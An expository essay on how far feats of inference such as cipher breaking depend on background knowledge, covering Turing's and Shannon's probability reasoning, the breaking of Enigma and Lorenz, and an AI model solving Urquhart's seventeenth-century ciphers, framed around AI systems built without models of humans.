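# How much feats of inference depend on background knowledge: codebreaking, decipherment, geolocation, re-identification and AI without models of humans

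## What a solver brings and what the data supplies

Codebreakers have read messages from machines they had never seen, and scholars have deciphered a script whose language nobody had identified. Others have worked out where a photographer stood from a single picture, or put names to anonymous records. The evidence in such cases often looks far too thin for the result, but solvers succeed partly because they never start from the evidence alone. Background knowledge is everything a solver knows before seeing the data, including the language of a message, the habits of the people who sent it, public records, physics and mathematics. How much such feats depend on it has become a practical question in AI safety, where some researchers want capable systems that contain no model of human beings.

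Suppose a solver has the four-letter message XYYX and knows that each letter stands for some other letter throughout. Ravi and Knight (2008), in *Attacking Decipherment Problems Optimally with Low-Order N-gram Models*, use this message to show that a short cipher may have no single answer, because it could be *peep*, *noon* or *anna*. If the solver also knows that the message answers the question "When do we meet?", it takes no cleverness to see that it is *noon*. The solver gets only a pattern from the message, in which the outer letters match and so do the inner ones, and has to bring the English vocabulary and the knowledge that people who arrange meetings name times.

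The same method works on more impressive feats. We can list what the solver knew beforehand and what the data added, then remove items from the first list and ask what would have failed without them. The removal step is needed because a solver may have known many things that made no difference.

Some background knowledge is about people, such as their languages, their habits and the records they keep. Some is about the physical world, such as how high the sun stands at midday in June. The rest is about mathematics and machines, such as how to count arrangements or how the wheels of a cipher machine turn. Solving XYYX took knowledge of people and a little mathematics (a substitution cipher leaves repeats in place), but no physics. A table showing that E makes up about 12 per cent of English text belongs with knowledge of people, even though it looks like mathematics, because it describes what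 people write.

### Bayes' rule and bits

Bayes' rule describes how to combine prior knowledge with data. In words: how far to believe a theory after seeing the data depends on how far one believed it before, and on how much better it predicts the data than its rivals do. Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that reached general readers in typeset form only in 2015, called this the "factor principle":

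new odds of the theory = prior odds × (chance of seeing such data if the theory holds ÷ chance of seeing them if it does not)

In one of Turing's examples, three messages of a new kind arrive, all with V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and the codebreaker must decide whether this is a rule of the cipher or chance. Turing first estimated how likely such a rule was before anyone looked at the messages. He put the chance that a cipher would fix two neighbouring letters at all at perhaps 1 in 500 ("a complete guess"), the chance that it would fix these two places at 1 in 15, and the chance that the pair would be VG at 1 in 676. Multiplied together, these give about 1 in 5 million. If the rule holds, all three messages were certain to have VG there. If letters fall at random, the chance of VG in all three is 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. Multiplying the prior odds by 309 million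 gives odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule.

Every term of the formula depended on background knowledge, so the result did not come from the messages alone. The 1 in 5 million rested on a codebreaker's experience, and the 1 in 309 million on an assumption about how letters are distributed when no rule fixes them. Turing added that the argument was partly fallacious because it allowed only two theories. For example, the cipher might have been a simple substitution in which VG stood for a common pair such as TH. The calculation can only compare theories the solver has thought of, so knowing which theories to consider is also background knowledge.

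The prior estimates can be rough. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that only extreme errors in the prior probabilities do much damage in practice, because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with length while the measures of uncertainty are logarithmic. His exception was an intercepted message between Martian invaders, where the priors would be so uncertain as to be almost meaningless.

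Information is usually measured in bits, a logarithmic unit. Each bit halves the number of possibilities still open, so ten bits pick one item out of 1,024. In *That Alien Message*, a story about people who decode a transmission from another universe, Yudkowsky (2008) notes that nobody can expect one more bit of data to remove more than half of the remaining probability.

Measuring information in bits shows how much of the solution to XYYX came from the message and how much from the solver. There are 456,976 strings of four letters, so a solver who treats them all as equally likely needs 18.8 bits to identify the right one. Only 650 fit the pattern, and choosing among them takes 9.3 bits. The message therefore supplied 9.5 bits, and the solver had to supply the other 9.3.

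Shannon worked through one such calculation for a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has just 26 keys. He opened a book at random, landed in the middle of the word "increases", and used published frequency tables for English letters, pairs and triples to work out how probable the right reading became with each letter. The probability was 3 per cent after one letter, then 4, 11, 37 and, after the fifth, 100. A wrong reading was ahead after four letters, at 63 per cent, but the fifth eliminated it. These percentages depend on the tables, so a solver who knew no English would still have had 26 equally good candidates after five letters.

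### One cipher and several solvers

A simple substitution cipher swaps each letter for another according to a scrambled alphabet, which is the key. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), about 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying one takes 88.4 bits. A device that tried one key every microsecond would need trillions of years. Yet puzzle fans solve these ciphers with a pencil. As Shannon noted, a solver can test a guess about a single letter instead of a whole key, and a failed guess rules out a vast group of keys at once.

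What makes the tests possible is redundancy, the degree to which a language is predictable. A letter about which the solver knows nothing carries 4.70 bits. Suppose that a good knowledge of English leaves a cautious 1.5 bits of doubt about each letter. The difference, 3.2 bits, is what each letter of the message contributes towards finding the key, since most keys would turn the message into something that is not English. The length at which only one sensible solution remains (Shannon's "unicity distance") is then roughly

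letters needed = bits in the key ÷ bits gained per letter = 88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how predictable English is by having a subject guess a text one letter at a time. With no preceding text to see, the best first guess is a space, which is right about 18 per cent of the time. When the subject could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. From results like these, Shannon estimated the uncertainty at around one bit per letter. He remarked that anyone who speaks a language implicitly has "an enormous knowledge" of its statistics.

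Language models now play the same game. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the models' entropy estimates fall within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and keep improving up to about 10,000, though poems remain harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia. A 28-letter cipher is too short to benefit from the longer context.

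The figure of 28 is approximate. At one bit of uncertainty per letter the formula gives 24, and Ravi and Knight, who use 1.2 bits, get 25. Shannon estimated 27 in 1949. He used a lower redundancy, but this was offset because a short message does not use the whole key. Experiments put the true length between 20 and 30 letters. These differences matter little because the gap between a fluent solver and an ignorant one is much larger.

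| What the solver knows of English | Doubt left per letter (bits) | Gain per letter (bits) | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language well | about 1.5 | about 3.2 | about 28 |
| Frequencies of three-letter groups | 2.93 | 1.77 | 50 |
| Frequencies of letter pairs | 3.51 | 1.19 | 74 |
| Frequencies of single letters | 4.19 | 0.51 | 173 |
| Nothing | 4.70 | 0 | no length is enough |

The figures for the three kinds of frequency come from Ravi and Knight, who counted letters in 50 million words of text. A solver with only single-letter frequencies finds "the fox" and "het oxf" equally likely, since they contain the same letters. A solver with frequencies for letter triples prefers "the fox" by a factor of more than five million. Ravi and Knight also built a program that always finds the best-scoring key, so any mistakes come from limited knowledge or a short message, not from missing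 a better-scoring key. Using triples, but no knowledge of words or grammar, it worked well on messages of 64 letters or more. So a solver can make up for weak knowledge with more data, within limits.

Single-letter frequencies come close to those limits. Ravi and Knight report that 173 letters are generally too few in practice, and Turing's count of a thousand English letters shows why. N and O each appear 66 times, R appears 64 times, and C and W each appear 21 times. A solver who relies on that table has no reason to prefer a key over the same key with N and O exchanged. Shannon estimated that a frequency count on a 200-letter message safely sorts the alphabet into four groups, of 2, 9, 9 and 6 letters. This gains about 41 bits but still leaves some 190 trillion keys.

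At the bottom of the table, where the solver knows nothing of the language, the formula divides by zero. To this solver every string of letters is equally plausible, so even a million letters of cipher text rule out no key. The solver can still find patterns in the text. Shannon pointed out that in a simple substitution only the pattern of repeated letters matters, so XCPPGCFQ and ABCCDBEF pose the same problem. By Turing's count, two letters drawn at random from English text match about 6 times in 100, against fewer than 4 if all letters were equally common, and the substitution doesn't change that rate. A patient solver could therefore discover that the text is not random, and then which signs tend to go together and which groups recur.

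The data supplies structure, meaning the pattern of repeats and relations that a solver can find without knowing what any item stands for. To tell which sign is E, the solver also needs an anchor, a fact from outside the data that ties part of the structure to something in the world. A table of English letter frequencies can serve as an anchor, and so can a place name that the solver has good reason to expect in the text. More ciphertext adds to the structure but never supplies an anchor, and without one, working harder gets the solver no closer to identifying a letter.

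### Assumptions that need not concern people

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that no learner, however good, can generalize from data alone. Suppose objects have three yes-or-no features, so that there are eight possible objects, and an unknown rule sorts them into two classes. There are 256 possible rules. After the learner has seen the correct class of seven objects, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. The learner needs some basis beyond the data for preferring one rule. Mitchell called this a bias, using the word neutrally.

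David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, generalise the point. They concern how well a learner does on examples it has not already seen, since the ability to repeat old examples is not usually what anyone wants to measure (Wolpert 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). If every possible learning situation has equal weight, all learning algorithms do equally well on average, and a sophisticated one does no better than random guessing.

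The equal weighting is contested. Wolpert grants that the real world does not weight situations equally, and that this is why some algorithms do better than others in it, but he asks anyone who proposes particular weights to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that Wolpert should have to justify the equal weights. They seem to have a point, since treating every conceivable world as equally likely is itself a strong assumption. Either way, a learner that generalises well does so partly because its assumptions suit the situations it meets.

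The assumptions in these arguments need not be about humans. They could be a preference for simple rules, or an expectation that similar objects belong to the same class. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones, contains no facts about people. Such assumptions can help a learner find much of the structure in its data. But they will not reveal that X stands for E, because which mark people use for which sound is an accident of history that simplicity does not predict.

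### Human models

A human model is a representation inside an AI of how people think, behave or communicate. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) apply the term both to systems that learn what people value or approve of and to systems that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour. Under a definition this broad, even a table of English letter frequencies is a small part of a human model.

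An AI may lack a model of humans because nobody gave it one or because it could not form one, and these are very different conditions. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI is much less likely to develop human models if it learns in a virtual world generated by a program than if it learns from human text and video. Their judgement concerns the data the system sees and places no limit on what a capable system could work out later. They also warn that the separation is imperfect. Designing a city's transit system inherently involves humans, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever made them.

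The cipher solvers show how much this can matter. Given a thousand letters of ordinary, unenciphered English prose, the solver who knew no English can count the letters and draw up Turing's table within minutes. With a few million words, it can also count pairs and triples of letters, and can then solve a message of 64 letters. A solver with the same abilities that receives only cipher text, however much, still cannot identify a single letter.

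## Enigma and Lorenz: two German cipher machines worked out unseen

In a message enciphered with a scrambled alphabet, every pattern comes from the underlying language. A cipher machine adds other patterns, because its wheels follow the same rules whatever the operator types, and a mathematician can look for these without understanding the message. Codebreakers used those patterns to work out two German military machines they had never seen. Marian Rejewski, a mathematician in Warsaw, found the wiring of the military Enigma in the winter of 1932–33. Nine years later Bill Tutte and colleagues at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, reconstructed the Lorenz teleprinter cipher machine from about 4,000 characters. Both also relied on facts about Germans, Rejewski more heavily than Tutte.

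### The doubled message key

Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with 26 lamps in place of type. Pressing a key sent current through a plugboard, which swapped six pairs of letters, and then through three irregularly wired drums. A fixed reflecting drum at the far end sent the current back through the three drums by a different path, then through the plugboard again to a lamp, which showed the cipher letter. The right-hand drum moved one place at every key press, so the same key usually lit a different lamp the next time. At any one position the machine exchanged letters in pairs, so if pressing T lit Z, pressing Z lit T.

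The Polish Cipher Bureau had bought the commercial Enigma, which was wired differently from the military version and had no plugboard. Nobody in Warsaw knew how the wires ran inside the military drums, and 26 wires can cross a drum in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. The bureau had already set up a cryptology course in Poznań for mathematics students who were fluent in German, and in September 1932 it hired three of them, including Rejewski. In *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski later judged that knowing German had been less useful than knowing mathematics.

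He exploited a German precaution against poor radio reception. Each day, every operator in a network started from the same prescribed drum position. For each message, the operator then chose three letters, called the message key, and typed them twice. Every message therefore began with six cipher letters. The first and fourth stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

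Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three such openings: dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. In the first message, a d in first place goes with a v in fourth place. In the second, v goes with p, and in the third, p goes with f. A solver can write down the chain d, v, p, f without knowing what any operator typed. With 60 to 80 messages from one day, the chains close into loops that cover the whole alphabet. In Rejewski's example the loops for the first and fourth places were:

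(dvpfkxgzyo) (eijmunqlht) (bc) (rw) (a) (s)

The loops come in pairs of equal length, which Rejewski proved must happen whenever a machine exchanges letters in pairs. He also proved that two letters exchanged at the first position always lie in different loops of the same length, and that one known exchange between two loops fixes all the others between them. There are ten ways to match the two long loops and two ways to match the two-letter loops, which makes 20 possibilities for the first position. The loops for the other two positions allow 27 and 13. That left 20 × 27 × 13 = 7,020 possibilities for the day. So far, the only fact about Germans that Rejewski had used was their rule for sending keys.

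To choose among the 7,020 possibilities, Rejewski guessed that bored operators would often press the same key three times. In the example, a and s are the only loops of one letter, so the cipher version of AAA has to begin with s. Three of the day's message keys began with s, and only one of them, syx scw, also fitted the loops for the other places. Accepting it leaves 180 possibilities. Rejewski knew that the guess was right because it turned many other message keys into BBB and CCC. When the German authorities later forbade triple letters, operators began to avoid using any letter twice, which also helped the codebreakers.

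Rejewski's guess about the operators supplied about 13 bits, but a solver who knew nothing of boredom could have found them another way. Each of the 7,020 possibilities turns the day's traffic into a different list of message keys. Only about one in nine lists of 80 random keys contains a triple of the same letter, such as AAA, so a list with five of them is very unlikely to appear by chance, even among 7,020 lists. The solver would only have to suspect that the keys were not random and look for a simple pattern. The guess saved Rejewski an enormous amount of labour because he worked by hand, but a solver with a fast computer could do without it.

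### Six equations and a bought key list

Rejewski now knew how the machine had exchanged the letters at six successive positions. He called the six exchanges A to F and wrote an equation for each. The first, in slightly simplified form, was:

A = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹

S is the plugboard, N is the right-hand drum, and Q is the other two drums and the reflector combined. P moves each letter to the next one in the alphabet, because the drum has turned one place, and a raised −1 means the step is reversed. The terms are written from left to right in the order of the current's path, in through the plugboard and the right-hand drum, round the rest of the machine and back out. By the second key press the drum has turned two places, so P² replaces P, and so on up to P⁶.

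This made six equations with three unknowns, S, N and Q. In 1980 Rejewski still did not know whether anyone could solve them without more data. In December 1932 he received German key lists for September and October, which French intelligence had bought from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher office, and passed to Warsaw. The lists gave the plugboard connections for each day, so he now knew S.

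Rejewski did the rest with algebra. He moved S to the known side, adjusted each equation for the turning of the drum, and multiplied each one by the next. Q then appeared in the same combination in every product, so he could eliminate it. The resulting equations linked each known product to the next through a single unknown, N P N⁻¹. Each link allowed dozens of solutions, but only one satisfied two links at once, and it gave the wiring of the right-hand drum apart from its rotation.

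German operators changed the order of the drums every quarter. September and October fall in different quarters, so a different drum stood on the right in each month, and the same method gave him both drums. He then worked out the third drum and the reflector with little difficulty. An operating manual that had arrived with the lists helped him settle the remaining details, because it contained a specimen message with its genuine cipher text and settings.

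The simplified equation leaves out one part, a fixed entry drum that carried current from the plugboard to the moving drums. On the commercial Enigma, the wires reached this drum in keyboard order, starting Q, W, E, R, T, Z. Rejewski assumed that the military machine was wired the same way. His calculations failed repeatedly, and the bureau considered giving up. Then he guessed that the Germans had wired the entry drum in alphabetical order, and the numbers, in his words, "began flowing from my pencil". Rejewski thought that the British had been stuck at the same point. When the Poles shared their results at a meeting in July 1939, the British codebreaker Dillwyn Knox's first question was about this wiring.

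Nobody could have tried all 4 × 10²⁶ orders. Alphabetical order was worth trying because people use it as a default, though a solver who knew the alphabet and preferred simple hypotheses would probably also have tried it early. Rejewski later found that the wiring could also be deduced. His knowledge of the commercial machine had set him back, and he wrote that buying it had "greatly impeded the task".

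Rejewski showed that he could have worked out the machine without the key lists, given two days on which the drums had the same setting but the plugboard settings differed. There are 105,456 drum settings, so several hundred days of traffic should contain such a pair, though finding and using it would have taken a great deal of checking. Rejewski doubted that his director would have paid several people to work for a long period with no certainty of success, and he called the intelligence material the decisive factor. That seems right for Warsaw in 1932, but a more patient solver with plenty of intercepted traffic would not have needed the lists, which came from a traitor in Berlin.

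Reading messages day after day took more knowledge of Germans. The Poles could find one part of the daily settings because most messages began ANX, from the German *an* ("to") and an X for the space. When they tried this in 1937 on the network of the SD, the Nazi party's security service, it failed, and the deciphered text looked like nonsense apart from the word *ein*. They then noticed that the repeats in the nonsense were four letters long and a multiple of four letters apart. An officer had evidently encoded the message with a book of four-letter groups before a clerk enciphered it, and had spelled out *ein* because the book did not contain it. Anyone could have found the groups of four, which are structure, by counting. The Poles could tell from the word *ein*, which was an anchor, that they had the machine's settings right.

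### Cribs and habits at Bletchley Park

Most of the Polish methods exploited the procedure operators used to send their message keys, and the German forces kept changing that procedure. A change in September 1938 made the Poles' card files useless on the military networks, and by the autumn of 1940 another had made the perforated sheets that replaced them useless too. Alan Turing, who arrived at Bletchley Park in September 1939, worked from the text of the messages instead. He used cribs, which are guesses at the plain text behind part of a secret message. *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* describes this approach as far more powerful than the method behind the Poles' codebreaking machine.

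A flaw in Enigma helped codebreakers place a crib, a piece of text they expected to find in the message. Copeland explains in *Enigma* that the reflecting drum prevented the machine from enciphering a letter as itself. Suppose a codebreaker expects the word WETTERBERICHT ("weather report") somewhere in the made-up cipher line QFTZXNRKLEMUAIPDYG. The line has 18 letters and the crib has 13, so the crib can start in six places.

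| Crib starts at | Letter that would stand for itself | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1st letter | T, at the 3rd letter | no |
| 2nd letter | R, at the 7th letter | no |
| 3rd letter | E, at the 10th letter | no |
| 4th letter | none | yes |
| 5th letter | I, at the 14th letter | no |
| 6th letter | E, at the 10th letter | no |

Only the fourth letter will do:

```
cipher:  Q F T Z X N R K L E M U A I P D Y G
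crib:          W E T T E R B E R I C H T
```

Real lines rarely give such a clear result. A wrong place survives this test about 60 per cent of the time with a crib of 13 letters, and a little under 10 per cent with a crib of 60. Once the crib is in place, it shows that the machine turned W into Z at the fourth letter, E into X at the fifth, and so on. Copeland counts more than a thousand million million possible settings, but a wrong one would produce any given match only about once in 25 tries, so two dozen matches are in principle enough to single out the right setting. Bletchley searched for it with machines called bombes, designed by Turing, Gordon Welchman and the engineer Harold Keen. By 1942 Bletchley was deciphering about 39,000 Enigma messages a month.

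The search needed only logic and wiring, but the crib had to come from someone who knew what Germans were likely to send. Weather reports were a good source of cribs. *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, a web history from Codes and Ciphers, describes how U-boats reported the weather in a short code of 11 letters, one for each condition and always in the same order. With a code book captured from the submarine U-559, the British could work out exactly what an operator had typed if they knew what weather his boat had reported. Although the state of the sea is a physical fact, they could not have worked out from physics which letter a German table assigned to it.

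Operators' carelessness also helped. *The History of Hut 6*, the official history of the section that worked on army and air force Enigma, describes an SS key called Orange. It occasionally "cillied", meaning that operators chose predictable message settings, and the codebreakers broke it from time to time.

The best-known idea of this kind came from John Herivel, a 21-year-old mathematician who had been at Bletchley for only a few weeks. One evening in February 1940, in his lodgings, he imagined a German operator starting the day. As MacTutor's *John William Jamieson Herivel* tells it, this operator would turn the lettered ring on each wheel to the day's secret setting, put the wheels into the machine and then choose three letters for the first message. A lazy operator would leave the wheels roughly where they were, so the three letters, which every operator sent unencrypted, would be close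 to the secret ring setting. The letters from many stations' first messages would then cluster around that setting. If each ring lay within one letter of the cluster's centre, only 27 of the 17,576 possible ring settings would remain.

The codebreakers searched for clusters for more than three months and found none. On the night of 22 May 1940, twelve days after Germany attacked France, Herivel's colleague David Rees noticed several openings close together among the messages of 20 May. By morning he had broken the key that Bletchley called Red, which the Luftwaffe used to communicate with ground troops.

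Herivel's idea depended on imagining what another person did in the morning, and it is hard to see how he could have reached it otherwise. Still, its prediction could be checked against the data, and for months the check failed. A solver with no notion of laziness could have discovered the same relation by comparing the ring settings with the first messages on days that were already solved. Unlike Herivel, that solver would have needed a supply of solved days first.

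### One Lorenz message, sent twice

In mid-1941 British listening stations began intercepting enciphered teleprinter messages between Athens and Vienna. Bletchley called the system Tunny. A teleprinter represents each letter by five symbols, each a dot or a cross, which allows 32 letters. The Lorenz machine enciphered each message by producing a stream of key letters and adding one to each letter of the text, symbol by symbol. Two like symbols make a dot, and two unlike symbols make a cross. Adding the same key letter again restores the original, so a second machine with the same settings can decipher the message.

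John Tiltman, one of Bletchley's senior codebreakers, recognised the principle because he knew of an earlier cipher that used it, the Vernam system, according to *Codes and Ciphers' The Lorenz Cipher*. Traffic from a faulty machine helped to confirm that the system used teleprinter code. *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), an edition of the internal *General Report on Tunny* of 1945, reports that on 22 July 1941 a fault turned the first symbol of every letter into a dot. Only 16 letters appeared in those messages, as expected if the system used the international teleprinter code. The fault also garbled the openings that operators sent unenciphered. The codebreakers recognised H/INRICH and TH/O3OR as Heinrich and Theodor, which told them what the signs / and 3 stood for.

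An additive cipher is seriously weakened if an operator sends two messages with the same key, because adding the two cipher texts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two plain texts. Tutte's 1998 lecture *FISH and I* uses an English example to explain how to separate them. The codebreaker tries a likely word such as LONDON at each position in one message and works out what the other message would have to contain there. The result is gibberish at most positions, but at one it is IMPENE, which suggests IMPENETRABILITY, and the extra letters reveal more of the first message. In a German example on the Bill Tutte Memorial website, ROEM EINS ("Roman one") yields IN FRAGE, which a German speaker can extend to KOMMT NICHT IN FRAGE ("out of the question").

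At first this produced only fragments. On 30 August 1941, a German operator sent a long message twice with the same twelve-letter indicator, HQIBPEXEZMUG. According to the popular account *The Lorenz SZ40/42 cipher attachment*, the receiving station had asked for a repeat. The operator retyped the text by hand with different spacing, spelling mistakes and corrections, so the two versions slipped out of step. By the 3,976th letter, where the shorter version ended, they were more than a hundred letters apart. Good and colleagues note that this made the pair much easier to read than earlier ones, because the version that was ahead showed the next letters of the other. Tiltman read both to the end of the shorter one. He added the plain text to the cipher text to get 3,976 letters of key.

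Tiltman's method depended on his knowledge of German, but a solver could in principle have worked out this pair with much less. Wherever two texts agree letter for letter, their sum is a row of dots, so someone who knew no German could have noticed any long stretch where they matched. Once one version has fallen a letter behind, a single correct guess yields the next letter, and so on until the typing differs again. There the output turns to gibberish, and the solver has to work out what the typist changed. Tiltman could tell text from gibberish because he knew German, while someone who didn't would have had to learn the difference from the passages already recovered, with an interruption perhaps every 40 letters. This would have been slow and might have failed.

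### A period of 41

The key was 3,976 letters of apparently random symbols and contained no German. Bletchley's Research Section spent the rest of 1941 trying, without success, to work out what kind of machine had produced it. The section looked separately at each of the five streams of dots and crosses that make up the letters, and wrongly assumed that each was the sum of two or more sequences that repeated at short, regular intervals. Good and colleagues blame the long delay on this assumption.

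After about three months the head of the section gave Tutte a copy of the key. Tutte had learned to write out a text in rows of a fixed width and look for patterns that recur down the columns. If something in the stream repeats every 41 symbols, the repeats line up when the rows are 41 symbols wide, or any multiple of 41. He took a hint about which width to try from the indicators. The letter J never appeared in them, which left 25 possible letters for most places, and two more letters were always missing from the twelfth place, which left 23. The numbers 25 and 23 might be the sizes of wheels. Tutte tested both at once by writing out the first stream in seven rows of 575, which is 25 times 23, though he admitted that he had little faith in the idea and mainly thought it best to look busy.

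The columns showed nothing unusual, but he noticed many repeats along a diagonal, which meant that patterns were recurring one place early, 574 symbols apart. He wrote the stream out again at that width and found plenty of repeats five or six symbols long. According to the Bill Tutte Memorial, a cipher machine seemed unlikely to have a wheel with 574 positions, so he tried a width of 41, a prime factor of 574, and the result was better still.

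Tutte could now split the first stream into two parts. One came from a wheel with 41 positions, which he called a chi wheel and which moved one place with every letter. The other came from a psi wheel with 43 positions, which sometimes moved and sometimes stayed still. The earlier assumption had ruled out this irregular movement.

The whole Research Section then joined in. For each of the other four streams, they factorised the distances between repeated seven-symbol patterns and found a chi wheel and a psi wheel. Next they had to explain when the psi wheels moved. An indicator had twelve letters, and ten seemed to give the starting positions of the ten wheels already found. That left only two letters to control the movement. If each psi wheel moved independently, five letters would be needed, so the team inferred that all five moved together. This fitted the data, and they found that the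 movement depended on two more wheels, with 37 and 61 positions.

The twelve wheels have 501 positions in total, each set to a dot or a cross. The recovered key contained 19,880 symbols, about 40 for each unknown setting, so there was plenty of evidence for someone who knew what to look for. The period of 41 also left a strong trace. Good and colleagues report that neighbouring symbols in the psi part were the same about three-quarters of the time. If one records whether each symbol in the first stream differs from the one before, entries 41 places apart should therefore agree about 62% of the time, compared with 50% at an unrelated distance. Over nearly 4,000 symbols, that gives almost 500 extra matches, while chance would seldom produce 100. A computer could test every distance up to 1,000 in a moment.

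Tutte's work on Lorenz is the strongest case for inference without knowledge of the target. He used no German and no insight into the operators. Expecting a machine built of wheels helped him go from 574 to 41, but anyone looking for simple structure would try repetition early on. The Research Section had the same expectation, and it misled them for months. As for luck, Tutte pointed out that if he had missed the diagonal, he would have gone on to the other four streams, and the fifth did have a wheel of 23. A mathematician who had never heard of Germany could probably have done the same with those 3,976 letters, but would not have had them without Tiltman.

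Tutte thought the Germans had also helped by putting too many long runs of the same symbol in their psi wheels. In his view, the machine would have stayed secret if they had made only one of their two mistakes, this one or sending the long message twice. They soon corrected the wheel patterns, and Tutte's method no longer worked on another 1,000 letters of key that Bletchley recovered in early 1942. The section had to call on skilled linguists to read a pair of messages with almost the same settings.

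### Reading Tunny with very little German

Once the codebreakers knew how the machine worked, they still had to find the settings for each message. At first they relied on cribs again, trying stock phrases such as SPRUCHNUMMER ("message number") and OBERKOMMANDO WEHRMACHT ("armed forces high command") in one position after another until the resulting key looked like something the wheels could produce. This method also depended on comparing indicators between messages. Eventually the Germans replaced the twelve-letter indicators with a single number.

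Tutte then devised a method that used almost no knowledge of the text. The codebreaker looks only at where each stream changes from one symbol to the other. For the first two streams, he marks a dot where both change or neither does, and a cross where only one does. Tutte calculated that the psi wheels alone would give dots about 70 per cent of the time, because they so often stood still, and that military German would give them about 60 per cent of the time. Together they would give dots about 54 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54). If the codebreaker tries the first two chi wheels in all 41 × 31 = 1,271 relative positions, the correct one should therefore agree with the cipher text about 54 per cent of the time, and the wrong ones about half the time. In a message of 4,000 letters, that means about 2,160 agreements instead of 2,000, and chance moves the count by only about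 30.

Counting this by hand for every message was impractical, so Post Office engineers mechanised it, which led to the Colossus electronic computers. Tutte later extended the method to find unknown wheel patterns. He succeeded with one message of 15,000 letters, without a second message on the same key.

The calculation uses only one fact about German, the figure of 60 per cent. A solver could do without even that, because any noticeable bias in the text, in either direction, would make one of the 1,271 positions stand out. Someone who knew the design of the machine but no German could therefore have set the chi wheels. At Bletchley, the psi wheels were then removed by hand, mostly by members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, and this work relied on recognising German as it emerged.

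## Historical ciphers and curve seeds solved by AI models in 2026

Bletchley Park could count thousands of letters of Tunny traffic, but most of the old ciphers that hobbyists still work on fill only a page or two, and nobody has the keys. *‘Mixed feelings’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of such ciphers, says people using AI have cracked most of the list since mid-September 2026. They used general-purpose language models, which had learned from far more text than any codebreaker could read, so the speed of the solutions doesn't show how much of that text each one needed.

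### Thomas Urquhart's numbers

*Logopandecteision*, a 1653 book by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart, ends with two lines of 32 numbers under the title Cyphral Distich. The first line begins 5, 3, 27, 38 and the second 25, 15, 13, 6. The journal *Notes and Queries* posed them as an open problem in 1899. Most people who tried to solve them looked for a hidden alphabet in which each number stood for a letter or a word.

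In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 to solve an unsolved cipher, avoiding any that allowed many plausible answers and any that thousands of people had already attacked. The model solved the Cyphral Distich in 44 minutes without help. It found that the cipher's numbers come straight after 32 short paragraphs in Urquhart's book, which he called Proquiritations, and that he emphasized the number 32. A poem beside the cipher promises the reader "his own heart's wishes", and the paragraphs repeatedly end by naming a wish or a desire. These clues suggested that the key was the book itself.

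The first number in each line gives the position of a word in the first paragraph, the second number gives the position of a word in the second paragraph, and so on. The first letters of these words spell out the message. The first number is 5, and the fifth word of the first paragraph gives the opening letter, O. The second line starts again at the first paragraph, where the 25th word gives an M.

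| Paragraph | Number in line 1 | Letter | Number in line 2 | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | O | 25 | M |
| 2 | 3 | G | 15 | A |
| 3 | 27 | O | 13 | K |
| 4 | 38 | D | 6 | E |

The first line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second, which rhymes with it, reads "make him the supreme ruler of this land". Frequency analysis could not have produced this solution, because the same number stands for a different letter in each paragraph. The number 3 appears five times in the first line and stands for G, R, E, O and A.

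The same numbers would give a different text with another book. In Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, the fifth word of the first paragraph is "years" and the third word of the second paragraph is "are", so the message would begin YA instead of OG. Anyone free to choose the 32 paragraphs could make the first line spell almost any text of the right length. In each paragraph, Urquhart usually took the first word that began with the letter he needed, so small numbers tend to go with common initials (T twice has the number 1), and the largest number, 70, goes with K. This faint hint is far too little to recover a sentence.

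Once the book and the rule are fixed, though, the solver can adjust almost nothing, although one word count depends on treating the Latin phrase *hinc inde* as a single word. A wrong rule would yield the initials of 64 arbitrary words. English is so predictable that each letter of a readable text provides two or three bits of evidence against such an accident, or well over 100 bits in total. If the model had tried a million other rules first, that would reduce the total by only 20 bits.

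The model used several facts about people. It had to know English, and it treated Urquhart's remarks as clues that an author had left for an attentive reader. It used Urquhart's royalism only as a check afterwards. A solver that didn't know why people write puzzles could still have noticed that 32 paragraphs were followed by two lines of 32 numbers, and could have learned from the book which letters tend to follow which in English. That solver would still have needed the book, which is the anchor here.

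### The longer cipher and the missing copies

An earlier book by Urquhart, *The Jewel* (1652), has 284 numbered pages and contains a cipher of 285 numbers, the Cyphral Octastich. Claude Fable 5.1 solved this cipher too, by matching the numbers to pages instead of paragraphs, so the tenth number stands for a word on page 10. The deciphered text is an eight-line prayer for the return of Charles II, followed by "Amen, so be it."

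This cipher's solution can be checked without knowing English. According to Jaff's post, 231 of the 275 readable letters come from the first word on the page with that initial, and the other 44 are one to three words off, for reasons such as hyphens. A random word twenty words down a page would usually share its initial with an earlier word. Someone who could compare letters but not read them could therefore have discovered that the numbers correspond to words chosen this way, and that the rule was probably right.

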